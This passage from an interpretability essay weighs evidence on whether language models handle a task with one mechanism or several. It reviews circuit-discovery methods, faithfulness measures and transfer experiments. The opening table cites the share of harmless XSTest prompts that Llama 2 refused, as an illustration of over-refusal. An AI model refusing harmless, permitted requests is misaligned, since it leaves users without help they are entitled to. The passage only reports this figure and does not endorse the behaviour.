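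Training resembles selection in this respect. Suppose that a mechanism produced by training has a probability $p$ of giving some property to the output on a prompt. If one mechanism handles two prompts and always treats them alike, the probability that both outputs have the property is $p$. If two independent mechanisms handle them, it is $p^2$. The shared property therefore favours a single mechanism by a factor of

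$$\frac{p}{p^2} = \frac{1}{p}.$$

Multiplying this factor by the odds of a single mechanism before seeing the outputs gives the odds after seeing them. Suppose the earlier odds were 3 to 1 in favour of a single mechanism, because networks reuse machinery.

| Shared property | $p$ | Factor | Odds of one mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.95 | 1.05 | 3.2 to 1 |
| Refusal of a harmless request | 0.38 | 2.6 | 7.9 to 1 |
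| A rare, peculiar mistake | 0.02 | 50 | 150 to 1 |

The second row uses the share of harmless XSTest prompts that Llama 2 refused outright, and the other rows are invented. All the factors are probably too high, because a shared mechanism wouldn't always give two prompts the same treatment, and separate mechanisms from the same training wouldn't be fully independent.

When the shared property is a right answer, almost all the support for a single mechanism comes from the fourth premise. Limited capacity is a good reason to expect reuse, but other pressures work against it. Dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off activations, favours networks with spare components. Memorising a common fact may also be worth the capacity it uses, even when the network could work the fact out, as the direct link from Dallas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests.

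The best reply is that memorisation can't explain how a network handles prompts unlike anything in its training data. The network must use some general mechanism for those prompts, so reuse is a better guess. This argues strongly against thousands of separate memorised answers, but much less strongly against two or three general mechanisms.

Sober's point about useless traits suggests a way to get better evidence, since interference weights are such traits in a network. Suppose a model refuses two prompts, and ablating whatever produced the refusal on each one also changes the scores of the same odd set of irrelevant tokens. That would be much better evidence of a shared component than the refusals themselves, because separate mechanisms would be unlikely to have the same useless side effects.

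### Do people who seek explanations overgeneralise?

Inferring a shared cause is tempting even when the inference is weak, perhaps partly because trying to explain something leads people to look for broad patterns. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013) tested this idea in two experiments in *The Hazards of Explanation*, starting from the theory that a good explanation unifies many cases.

In the first, 240 people learned to sort ten imaginary vehicles into two categories, "Dax" and "Kez". Each vehicle had a unique colour, so anyone could sort them perfectly by memorising colours. Daxes also suited cold climates and Kezes hot ones. This pattern always held for half the participants. For the others, it failed for two of the ten vehicles, and which two changed on each pass through the set. After each answer, participants saw the right category and then either explained aloud why the vehicle might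 belong to it or said aloud what they were thinking. They continued until they sorted all ten correctly or had completed 15 passes.

When the pattern had exceptions, 52% of those who explained never sorted all the vehicles correctly, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. When the pattern was reliable, the explainers learned slightly faster, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. In both conditions, explaining helped people learn the features that fitted the pattern and made them worse at learning the colours. This is evidence against the simpler idea that explaining just makes people pay more or less attention overall.

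The second experiment asked 164 people to learn which of ten individuals often gave to charity. Each individual had an identifying name and picture, and age and personality followed patterns that either always held or had two exceptions each. Some participants explained each person's behaviour as they learned, while the others expected to explain it later. Explaining made no significant difference when the patterns always held, but it increased errors when they had exceptions. The increase was clearest for the exceptions. It appeared there by the second of five rounds and persisted to the last, even though participants saw the right answer every time.

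Williams and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Kuhn and Katz. Students in that study who had practised explaining causal claims became more likely to justify such claims by citing a possible mechanism and to ignore evidence about which factors varied together. That mistake would be serious in interpretability, where it is often easy to write a plausible story about a circuit.

These results may not apply directly to interpretability researchers. The participants were students and other members of a university community, and they had 7 to 10 seconds to study each item. Researchers can take months, examine exceptions individually and run new experiments. Williams and colleagues also designed the tasks to make explaining harmful, and they note that exceptions sometimes help people discover new regularities. In noisy data, ignoring exceptions can be the better strategy.

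Peters and co-authors draw on findings from across the cognitive sciences to argue that even professional scientists generalise too far by default, and that this is one reason many published results fail to replicate.

Some standard methods in interpretability would also do little to correct this habit. A circuit that fails on two prompts in ten can still meet the usual target for average faithfulness, and two exceptions in ten were enough to mislead many of the people who explained the vehicles. One could test whether researchers overgeneralise in practice by giving them data from artificial networks, some built with one mechanism for a task and some with two, and counting how often they report a single mechanism when there are two.

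## Evidence that one task can involve several mechanisms

Researchers can also test a method by giving it data that involve two mechanisms and checking whether it returns only one. Rai and colleagues did this by mixing prompts from two tasks, drawn from IOI, addition, entity binding and sequence completion. In entity binding, the prompt lists which object is in which box, such as a key in box D and a rose in box C, and the model should name the object in one of the boxes. In sequence completion, the model continues a repeated list of names.

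### Circuits for mixed tasks

For each pair of tasks, Rai and colleagues found one circuit from 600 prompts of the first task, another from 600 prompts of the second, and a third from 300 prompts of each. Every circuit kept the top-scoring 5% of connections. They then measured faithfulness on 200 new prompts from each task. These are the results for addition and entity binding in Llama 3.1 8B:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
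|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, but the mixed circuit works on both. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit's scores would have no reason to suspect two mechanisms. However, 28% of its connections appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. The mixed circuit is therefore mostly a combination of the two circuits rather than a new mechanism that handles both tasks.

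Llama 3.1 8B has roughly a million connections, so a circuit with 5% of them has about 50,000, which leaves plenty of room for two mechanisms. But a mixed circuit also worked on both tasks in GPT-2 small, where 5% is only about 1,600 connections. It scored 0.63 on both, while the sequence-completion circuit scored −0.47 on IOI. Even when IOI prompts made up only 40% of the data, the mixed circuit did as well on IOI as a circuit found from IOI prompts alone.

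The scoring method affects the result. With EAP-IG, the mixed circuit was reasonably faithful to both tasks in all ten combinations of model and task pair. With EAP, which needs less compute, this was true in seven of nine. In one exception, the mixed circuit for addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition but 0.08 on entity binding. Averaging can therefore combine two mechanisms into one faithful circuit, but it doesn't always do so. The experiment also doesn't show that ordinary tasks contain such mixtures, because the researchers chose tasks that were already different.

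### Variants of one task

To study single tasks, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of the four tasks. Some IOI prompts had three names, for example, and others had "Person X" and "Person Y" in place of names. In entity binding, the answer could be in any of eight positions in a list. The researchers found a circuit for each variant and tested it on variants that differed from it in one respect. If $f(C_i, D_j)$ is the faithfulness of variant $i$'s circuit on variant $j$'s prompts, the shortfall is

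$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j).$$

They counted a transfer as a failure if the shortfall was larger than resampling the test prompts would normally produce. Across the three models, the 136 pairs of variants divided as follows:

| Task | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | Transfer neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
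| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding supplies 101 of the pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task.

One-way transfer is hard to interpret. Suppose the circuit for three-name prompts works on two-name prompts, but not the reverse. The model might use the same mechanism for both, with an extra step for the third name. Or it might use two mechanisms that share some connections, and the three-name circuit happens to include enough of the two-name mechanism to work on two-name prompts. Rai and colleagues mention both possibilities.

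A third possibility is that the search found a poor circuit for one of the variants. On prompts with three-item lists in Qwen2.5 7B, the circuit for three-item lists scored only 0.41, while the circuit for eight-item lists scored 1.55. A circuit that does so badly on its own prompts would probably fail on others, whatever mechanism the model used.

The test also penalises only shortfalls. The eight-item circuit scored 1.98 on two-item lists, where the two-item circuit scored 1.11. This counts as a successful transfer, although the eight-item circuit produced almost twice the effect it was supposed to reproduce. Wu and Barez proposed a measure for single prompts that penalises departures in either direction, and it would turn 1.98 into 0.02.

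The one-way failures also vary widely in size. When the answer was in the last of eight positions, Qwen2.5's circuit for that position scored 0.93, while its circuit for the first position scored 0.27. For addition, no circuit fell short by more than about 0.03. The total of 86 includes both cases as one-way transfers, so it is weak evidence of different mechanisms.

The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence, because each circuit seems to lack something that the other variant needs. Three of these pairs, one in each model, compare IOI prompts that use names with ones that use letters. In GPT-2 small, the name circuit scored 0.56 on the letter prompts, while the letter circuit scored 0.83. On the name prompts, the letter circuit scored 0.60, while the name circuit scored 0.73. One plausible reason is that the word "Person" comes before every letter, which gives the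 model a cue that ordinary names lack.

Some of the other failures were narrow. One shortfall for the fourth and eighth positions in Qwen2.5 was 5.9 percentage points, against a threshold of 5.3. That threshold is probably too low, because it accounts for variation in the test prompts but not in the prompts used to find the circuit. The latter matters a lot, since two circuits found from separate halves of the same variant shared only 58% of the connections found in either. A fairer threshold would be based on finding several circuits for one variant and comparing their scores on the same prompts. The 27-point shortfall for letters in GPT-2 small would probably still count as a failure, but a 6-point shortfall might not.

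### Grouping prompts before averaging

Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts into groups before looking for circuits. Their method has four steps:

1. Score every connection on every prompt with EAP-IG.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total absolute score. This gives a list of ones and zeros.
3. Compress each list to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the main ways in which the lists differ, and use a standard clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar numbers.
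4. Find a circuit for each group in the usual way.

When the data mixed several tasks, the method put prompts from only one task in each group, although it had no access to the task labels. For the seven pairs of variants that failed to transfer in either direction, it put all of the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts into groups dominated by one variant.

The circuits for these groups were less clearly distinct. In four of the seven pairs, different circuits clearly covered different variants, compared with two of the seven when the researchers grouped prompts at random. For the other 129 pairs, the method did not consistently do better than random grouping. The researchers also had to set the number of groups within each task, because the method's own rule for choosing that number typically produced about ten groups where there were two or three variants.

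Even a perfect separation into groups may reflect different scores rather than different computation. In Llama 3.1, the method perfectly separated sums of two numbers from sums of three. Yet the circuits for the two tasks were interchangeable, as both scored 0.93 on sums of two numbers and 0.90 on sums of three. The two circuits shared only 36% of their connections, so low overlap isn't enough to show different computation either. Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms, which seems right.

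### What the attention heads receive

ACC++, a method from Franco and colleagues, gives more direct evidence because it identifies what information components pass to each other as well as which ones are connected. It also addresses why a head attends where it does, which the original attribution graphs do not explain.

A head's attention score depends on the residual stream at the position it attends from, $x_d$, and at the position it attends to, $x_s$. A fixed matrix $\Omega$ combines them, and a standard decomposition splits this matrix into pairs of directions $u_k$ and $v_k$ with strengths $\sigma_k$:

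$$x_d^\top \Omega\, x_s = \sum_k (x_d^\top u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k^\top x_s).$$

A pair of directions raises the score when the first position's projection onto $u_k$ and the second position's projection onto $v_k$ have the same sign. Each earlier component may write along many of these directions, and ACC++ treats what it writes along each one as a separate candidate signal.

ACC++ ranks the signals by how much they contribute to the head's final attention weight. This accounts for competition between positions, because a signal that raises every position's score equally doesn't change where the head attends. ACC++ then removes the highest-ranked signals until the weight falls below a threshold (2.5 times the average weight for IOI), and counts the removed signals as causes. It starts with the heads that directly affect the answer, then repeats the procedure for the heads that sent them signals,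 and so on back through the network. It doesn't require a corrupted prompt.

Franco and colleagues traced circuits for 3,000 IOI prompts, which used 15 wordings and both orders of the names, and compared the circuits by their shared connections and directions. How the circuits varied depended on the model. In GPT-2 small, they formed two clear clusters, one for each order of the names, and the wording made little difference. In Pythia 160M, they formed more and smaller clusters, which followed the wording instead of the order. Gemma 2 2B showed neither pattern clearly.

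The researchers then compared the most typical circuit from each of GPT-2 small's clusters. Both circuits include the same name mover head, but at the final "to" they send it signals that point in partly opposite directions. In one prompt, "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and another head writes a matching signal at the final "to". The name mover then attends to "Kelly" and copies it.

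That rule would give the wrong answer to "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", where the second name is "Daniel". On this prompt, the name mover seems to use more general cues about repeated or parallel structures. This is good evidence that the computation differs, because a cue that identifies the right name on one kind of prompt would identify the wrong name on the other.

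This evidence isn't conclusive. A language model wrote the descriptions of the signals, and in a larger automated test only 63% of GPT-2 small's signals had descriptions that reliably distinguished their strongest examples from random text. The comparison also uses only one typical circuit per cluster. A more direct test would remove the "second item" signal from many prompts and check whether the model fails mainly when the answer is the second name.

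Rai and colleagues' results for the same two orders are compatible with this finding, though they look different at first. In GPT-2 small, the circuit they found from prompts with the answer second scored 0.55 on prompts with the answer first, close to the 0.59 scored by those prompts' own circuit. Their circuits either include a connection or leave it out, and an included connection can carry any signal. A circuit found from one kind of prompt can therefore work on the other even if the two kinds use the same connection for different signals.

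Pythia's clusters are weaker evidence of different computation. Franco and colleagues compared typical circuits for two wordings, "working at" a place and "commuting to" it. Most of the heads matched and received similar signals. In the "commuting to" circuit, one head was also active at the final "to", perhaps because that wording contains "to" twice and the model has to distinguish them. This looks like an extra step in much the same mechanism.

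### The same heads in four languages

Franco and colleagues also traced IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese in mGPT, a multilingual model. Most of the active attention heads and MLP blocks were the same in every language, but the signals differed. The circuits clustered first by the order of the names and then by language, and Spanish and Portuguese mixed the most.

The average distance between two languages' circuits also correlated strongly with how much the languages differ in syntax (0.83) and ancestry (0.88). The correlations were similar in Gemma 2 2B. However, four languages form only six pairs, and four other measures of linguistic distance showed no significant correlation in Gemma.

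These results show that the same components can receive different signals in different languages, but they don't show that the model solves the task differently. A head might match a name to its role the same way in English and French, even if the words around the name produce signals in different directions. Showing that the computation differs would require something like the "second item" rule, which works for some prompts and would mislead the model on others.

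### When circuits vary for other reasons

Circuits can also differ because the measurements are unreliable. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, separate three kinds of variation. Circuits change when researchers draw new prompts from the same source or reword existing ones. A circuit's faithfulness also varies from one prompt to the next.

Some of the first kind comes from EAP-IG itself. The method multiplies an activation's total change by the average gradient, as if the activation changed at a steady rate between the corrupted prompt and the original. Suppose the activation instead rises by 1/3, 1 and 1/3 over three equal steps, while the gradient is 1, 0 and 1. The activation then raises the output by 1/3 + 0 + 1/3, or about 0.67, but EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 1.67 by the average gradient of 0.67 and gets 1.11.

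Wu and colleagues propose a method called CEAP that multiplies each step's gradient by the change in that step, which gives the correct 0.67:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\,\big(a^{k+1} - a^k\big).$$

Here $M$ is the measure of performance, $a^k$ is the activation after $k$ steps and $K$ is the number of steps. In tests on four models, the circuits CEAP found from different samples of prompts overlapped at least as much as those EAP-IG found, and often more, while faithfulness was similar. Some of the instability therefore came from the scores rather than the network.

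Rewording the prompts had a larger effect, even with CEAP. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts about subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The prompt templates fell into two groups, and circuits shared many connections within a group but almost none across groups. Circuits also depended on the template in the other tasks Wu and colleagues tried, including IOI.

One possible reason is the position of the noun the verb must agree with. In some agreement templates, such as "The teachers that the parent", that noun is the last word. In others, such as "The senators from the cities", it comes earlier, so the model needs attention to bring information about it to the end of the prompt. If this explains the two groups, they involve different computation. Low overlap alone can't establish a difference in computation, as the circuits for addition showed.

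In an example from Wu and colleagues, a circuit found on one subject-verb agreement prompt seems to do the opposite of what it should on another. They found the circuit using "The senators like to watch television shows and" and ran it on a prompt of the form "The teachers the parent". The full model gave the right form of the verb 0.12 more probability than the wrong form, while the circuit gave it 0.22 less.

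This may show only that the circuit did nothing useful on the second prompt. The connections outside a circuit keep their values from the corrupted prompt, which favours the other form of the verb, so the model would also favour the wrong form with an empty circuit. Showing that the borrowed circuit pushed the model towards the wrong form would require comparing its result with that of the corrupted prompt.

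Wu and colleagues conclude that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible, because people can express a task in unlimited ways. That conclusion seems too strong, since different wordings can share a mechanism and the agreement templates formed only two groups. However, researchers can't assume that a new template will belong to a group they have already studied.

### Does sparse training help?

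Having fewer connections might force a network to use the same mechanism for different wordings. Wu and colleagues examined code-writing models in which training had set most of the weights to zero. The two tasks were to close a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark and to continue correctly after "else" or "elif".

The evidence for such an effect is weak. For the quotation-mark task, circuits for different templates overlapped by 31% on average in a sparse model, compared with 37% in an ordinary model that predicted text about equally well. For the other task, both figures were about 39%. Among the sparse models, overlap between templates rose as the number of nonzero weights fell. But overlap between circuits for different tasks also rose, so the sparser models may simply have been using the same components for more purposes.

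### When the metric fails

The third kind of variation, faithfulness that differs from prompt to prompt, is often weak evidence about mechanisms. For one agreement prompt, a circuit of 31 connections had a faithfulness within 0.27 of the ideal value of 1, while some larger circuits had scores about 80 away from 1. These circuits were found from that prompt alone, so averaging over other prompts can't explain the poor scores.

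The usual cause is dividing by a very small change in the full network's performance, as in Wu and Barez's marketing question. Wu and colleagues confirmed this by measuring the gap between the circuit and the full network without dividing. Prompts where the full network's performance changed little tended to have worse faithfulness scores but smaller gaps.

They also found that on prompts where the network's performance changes more, the most important connections contribute much more, while minor ones contribute only slightly more. Suppose the important connections contribute 8 and the minor ones 2 on one prompt, while each group contributes 1 on another. A circuit with only the important connections captures 8 out of 10 on the first prompt and 1 out of 2 on the second. Its faithfulness is therefore higher on the first prompt (0.8 versus 0.5), even though it misses more there (2 versus 1).

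Wu and colleagues therefore prefer to add up the effects over all prompts before dividing. In this example, that gives a faithfulness of 9/12, or 0.75, while averaging the two scores gives 0.65. This is a sensible way to prevent a few prompts from dominating the result, but it gives little weight to prompts on which the network's performance barely changes, so a different mechanism on those prompts would be easy to miss.

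### Several mechanisms on one prompt

A network can also use several mechanisms on the same prompt. Rai and colleagues cite two earlier results. Nikankin and co-authors found that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm. Chughtai and co-authors found that when models recall facts, several independent mechanisms add their contributions to the answer.

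For example, suppose that one mechanism adds 2 to the score of every city in Texas and another adds 2 to the score of every capital. "Austin" gets 4, while "Houston" and "Paris" get 2 each, so the correct answer scores highest even though neither mechanism identifies the capital of Texas by itself. A circuit containing both mechanisms would be a correct account of this prompt, unlike the earlier circuit of $a$, $b$ and $c$, which combined connections that no prompt used together. But it would be wrong to describe the two mechanisms as successive steps.

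Heuristics for arithmetic could work in a similar way, with one favouring answers between 90 and 99 and another favouring answers that end in 5. If each covers only some sums, the model would use different combinations for different sums. A circuit found from hundreds of sums could contain most of the heuristics, so the near-perfect transfer between variants of addition doesn't show that addition has only one mechanism.

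Later work has found several mechanisms behind other tasks too. Gur-Arieh and co-authors found three interacting mechanisms for entity binding, where earlier researchers had described a single circuit. This might help explain why entity-binding circuits transferred so unevenly between positions in a list. In an earlier study of code, Rai and co-authors found that models have several competing mechanisms for balancing parentheses, and that errors occur when faulty mechanisms overshadow sound ones. A circuit for the whole task could correctly include both kinds, but explaining one mistake would also require knowing how much each mechanism contributed on that prompt.

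## What counts as the same mechanism

Anyone who claims that a model handles two prompts by different mechanisms needs a standard for when mechanisms are the same. Interpretability researchers use at least three standards, and often don't say which one they are using.

One standard is that the same components do the work. Researchers find a circuit for each set of prompts and compare the two, usually with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of connections in both circuits by the number in either:

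$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The Jaccard index can make circuits look less alike than they are. If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 60 of them, they have 140 distinct connections in total, so the index is 60/140, or 0.43.

Two circuits can also count as the same mechanism if they have the same function, so that one can replace the other. Researchers can check this for whole circuits with transfer tests, such as those of Rai and colleagues. In an interchange test, researchers patch an activation from one prompt into a run on another and check whether the output changes as it should if the activation plays the same role in both.

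The most demanding standard requires the same algorithm. Suppose a network has to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. It could sort the list and compare it with 1 to 10, or look for duplicates. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, built transformers by hand for both approaches. All were at least 96% accurate, so their answers alone would hardly distinguish them.

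These standards can conflict. In GPT-2 small, the same name mover head seems to receive different cues depending on the order of the names. The backup heads are different components that can perform the same function as the name movers.

The first standard barely applies between two networks, because the third head of a layer need not do the same job in both. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, treats shared function as the minimum for components to correspond. They may also correspond in their position, when they develop during training, how they connect to other components, and where they lie in the space of possible weights. Trott compared nine training runs of each of four Pythia models. Heads that attend to the previous token emerged after about 2 billion tokens in every run, but their positions varied more than their timing.

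Within one network, successful transfer between tasks is not enough to show that they share features. The mixed circuit for addition and entity binding worked on both tasks, but mostly because it combined two circuits.

### Different circuits for the same copying task

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether differences between circuits reflect differences in computation. Each of their prompts contains five unrelated words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target.

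The researchers varied only how common the words were. They counted tokens in the training text of the Pythia models and sorted lower-case words into four frequency bands with matching word lengths. A fifth set sampled words in proportion to their frequency. They searched for circuits with ACDC, which patches connections one at a time and discards those that barely affect the output. Using three samples for each set and five models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they obtained 75 circuits.

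Most of the circuits' apparent specialisation was variation that also appears when one repeats the search on new samples. In the largest model, the circuits for the rarest words were larger than those for the most common ones, and circuits from different bands had an average Jaccard index of only 0.37. But two circuits from the same band had an average index of only 0.39.

The circuits also worked on each other's words. On average, a circuit was only two or three percentage points less accurate on the other bands than on its own. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, however, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92% accurate on the two more common ones, while circuits from the more common bands were only 72% accurate on the rarer ones.

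Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to size, because the larger circuits contain most of the connections in the smaller ones. Results on a second task, subject–verb agreement, support this explanation. The circuits for rare words were not consistently larger in that task, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

The connections common to all five sets recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy in the largest model. Adding those that appeared in at least three sets closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. Redundancy could explain this. Suppose the network needs either connection $d$ or connection $e$, and small differences between prompts determine which one the search keeps. Then one of them must appear in at least three of the five circuits, even if neither appears in all five.

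Another of their results is weaker than it looks. They report that connections specific to one band helped the other bands 81–97% as much as their own. But the reported gains match the gap between the core common to all five sets and the full circuits, so the added connections seem to include many that several bands share. Such connections would be expected to help more than one band.

The conclusions also depend on how strictly one tests a circuit, because a common lenient test can make an incomplete circuit look almost perfect. This test keeps all the outgoing connections of any component with at least one connection in the circuit. Compared with keeping only the selected connections, it raised the accuracy of the core by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest.

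In an interchange test, the researchers replaced the residual stream at the final position with the stream from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output switched to the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band. But the swap usually worked best near the last layer, where the stream may already contain the answer, so two different mechanisms could pass this test if they represent the answer in the same way.

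### Could the tests have found a difference?

To check that their tests could detect different mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The model had to copy a word from the prompt after one cue, and ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer after the other. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention heads damaged copying but not memorised answers, and ablating MLP blocks did the reverse.

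The researchers then searched for circuits in those six models. Circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard index of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.21, and a circuit for one rule was only 58% accurate at choosing between two answers on the other. The tests can therefore detect a large difference, but they might miss a subtler one, such as the difference between two copying mechanisms that share many heads.

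Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge this limit and several others. They studied one family of models, two tasks and one kind of variation, mostly with one search method. Their copying test could reliably detect an advantage for a circuit's own band only if the advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. They also treated each connection as present at all token positions or at none, and did not examine features inside components. Two bands could therefore use the same connection at different positions, or for different signals, and the transfer test would not detect the difference.

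Word frequency did affect when the models' predictions settled on the final answer, which happened 78–90% of the way through the layers for rare words and 61–72% of the way through for common ones. The researchers don't know why, but the delay shows that two runs can differ even when they give similar results on transfer tests.

### How large are the parts?

The size of the components can also determine whether two mechanisms look the same. When Li and Subramani switched from attention heads and MLP blocks to neurons, the task circuit's median coverage of a single example's circuit fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

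The high figure is weak evidence of a shared mechanism for the task, because ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Every prompt passes through every block, so we learn little about what two prompts have in common from finding that they depend on the same one.

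The low figure is also consistent with the model reusing neurons across examples. Each single-example circuit contains 10% of the neurons, so a neuron appears in about 10% of these circuits on average. A neuron that appeared in 40% would recur four times as often as expected by chance, but would still fall short of the 50% needed to enter the task circuit.

The few neurons that met the threshold were often important. Ablating a task's own neurons reduced accuracy by 29.4 percentage points more than ablating those for other tasks. For IOI, however, ablating the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

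Features from sparse autoencoders are an alternative to neurons and whole blocks. In a preliminary test on Gemma 2 2B, they were about as specific to a task as neurons and only slightly more consistent across examples.

Two tasks can therefore use the same blocks but largely different neurons, and descriptions at both levels can be correct. Blocks are a reasonable unit for predicting the effect of removing a block, but they are poorly suited to finding out what distinguishes addition from IOI.

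The overlap between circuits also depends on the search method. Circuits that two methods found for the same task overlapped less than circuits that one method found for different tasks, so overlap alone can be misleading about whether two tasks share a mechanism.

### The same heads, but a different algorithm

Even when two prompts use the same components, the algorithm that researchers have attributed to those components may not fit both. Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as finding the names, ruling out the repeated one and outputting the other. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this description by inserting "Mary was happy" into the middle of the prompt. Both names then occur twice, so ruling out repeated names leaves none. In a harder version, "Mary" occurs three times and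 "John" twice.

GPT-2 small still preferred "Mary", though less strongly. The original circuit, run by itself, did better than the full model. These are the logit differences:

| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit found for these prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit did so well because researchers test a circuit by ablating every path outside it. In this circuit, only the second "John" has a path to the heads that detect repetition, so the ablation hides the repetition of "Mary" and the circuit rules out "John" as usual. In the full model, nothing hides the repetition of "Mary". Someone who looked only at the circuit's accuracy might conclude that the mechanism had generalised perfectly.

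Nainani and colleagues then looked for circuits that better matched the full model on the new prompts. The circuits they found contain the same 26 heads and all 110 original connections. Each extra "Mary" adds 10 connections, which carry information about the repeated name to the same heads. The original connections make up 92% of the connections in one new circuit and 85% in the other. By the standard of shared components, this is strong evidence of reuse. However, the new circuits recover only a little over three quarters of the full model's logit difference, so they may omit something that matters only on these prompts.

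The model must also have some way to choose between two repeated names. One early head attends mainly to whichever name comes first. When "Mary" occurred twice, the model's logit difference was 2.8 if "Mary" came first and 1.2 if "John" did. So the order of the names matters as well as repetition, but the three-step description leaves out order. Several rules would give the right name on ordinary IOI prompts, so success on those prompts can't show which rule the network follows.

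### One network, many explanations

In a very small network, researchers can count the explanations that fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that each gave every right answer without the rest of the network. Each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in an average of 535.8 consistent ways, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

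The researchers also worked in the other direction, from an algorithm to its place in the network. There are many ways to compute XOR, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They took two candidate algorithms and used interchange tests to look for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. Both algorithms had assignments of steps to neurons that passed perfectly, 159 in total.

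Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible only if they have the same aim and simplify the network in the same way, but give different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons. Such explanations differ from descriptions of an organ and of its cells, which can both be true.

The problem is probably smaller for richer tasks. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so a circuit can easily match it on all of them. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but larger networks had more. The median number of circuit interpretations was 38 with two neurons in each hidden layer and 910,000 with five. Language models are far too large for such a count, so the extent of the problem in them is unknown.

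If two algorithms fit the same network equally well, these tests may not settle whether two prompts involve the same algorithm. Méloux and colleagues suggest accepting any explanation that is good enough for prediction and control. That seems right for someone who wants to edit a model, but an explanation could meet that standard without showing that one mechanism produced all of the model's refusals.

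We may still be able to tell whether two networks follow the same algorithm without identifying the algorithm. Sun and Toneva create variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the task. They measure how well a linear transformation converts one network's activations into another's. If networks A and B follow the same algorithm, two variants of A should be no more alike than a variant of A and a variant of B. A score of 1 means this comparison can't separate the networks, and 0 means it always can.

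On the number lists, sorting networks scored an average of 0.01 against counting networks, while networks that sorted in different ways averaged 0.43 against each other. On IOI, the average score between GPT-2 and Pythia models was 0.13, compared with 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other. This agrees with earlier evidence that the two families have different IOI circuits. However, models in the same family also have similar training data, which might make their activations similar even if their algorithms differed.

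### Unstable measurements

Imprecise measurement also makes circuits differ, but this is a separate problem. Méloux and colleagues point out in their variance analysis that more data can reduce this instability but can't help us choose between explanations that fit equally well.

On a task of completing a date with a later year, two settings of the same search method found circuits of 10 and 28 connections in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. The circuits shared only three connections (a Jaccard index of 0.086), but they disagreed with the full model at almost the same rate, on 20% and 19% of prompts. This does not show that the circuits have the same function, because they might fail on different prompts.

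The same analysis found that circuits from paraphrased prompts had an average index of 0.80, compared with 0.56 for circuits from resampled prompts. The average for paraphrases leaves out subject–verb agreement, the task on which Wu and colleagues found that circuits from some templates shared almost no connections, so the difference may not show that wording matters less than the choice of sample.

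### Instructions and examples

Someone can ask a model for Japan's capital with an instruction ("The capital city of Japan is") or with examples ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). Function vectors are representations that trigger a task, and earlier researchers found that mostly different attention heads produce them for instructions and for examples.

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found another kind of task representation that the two styles largely share. They converted each attention head's output into the words it would most directly promote. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one head promoted words such as "cities" and "towns" on both prompts, although only the instruction contains the word "city". They use the term "lexical task heads" for heads whose outputs describe the task in this way. The two styles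 shared 73% of these heads on average across 17 tasks.

The definition is lenient. A head qualifies on a prompt if at least one of its top ten words is on a list of words that describe the task, and it qualifies for a style if this happens on at least 10% of that style's prompts. A head could therefore count as shared while promoting none of these words on most prompts of either style. The 73% figure covers only prompts that the model answered correctly.

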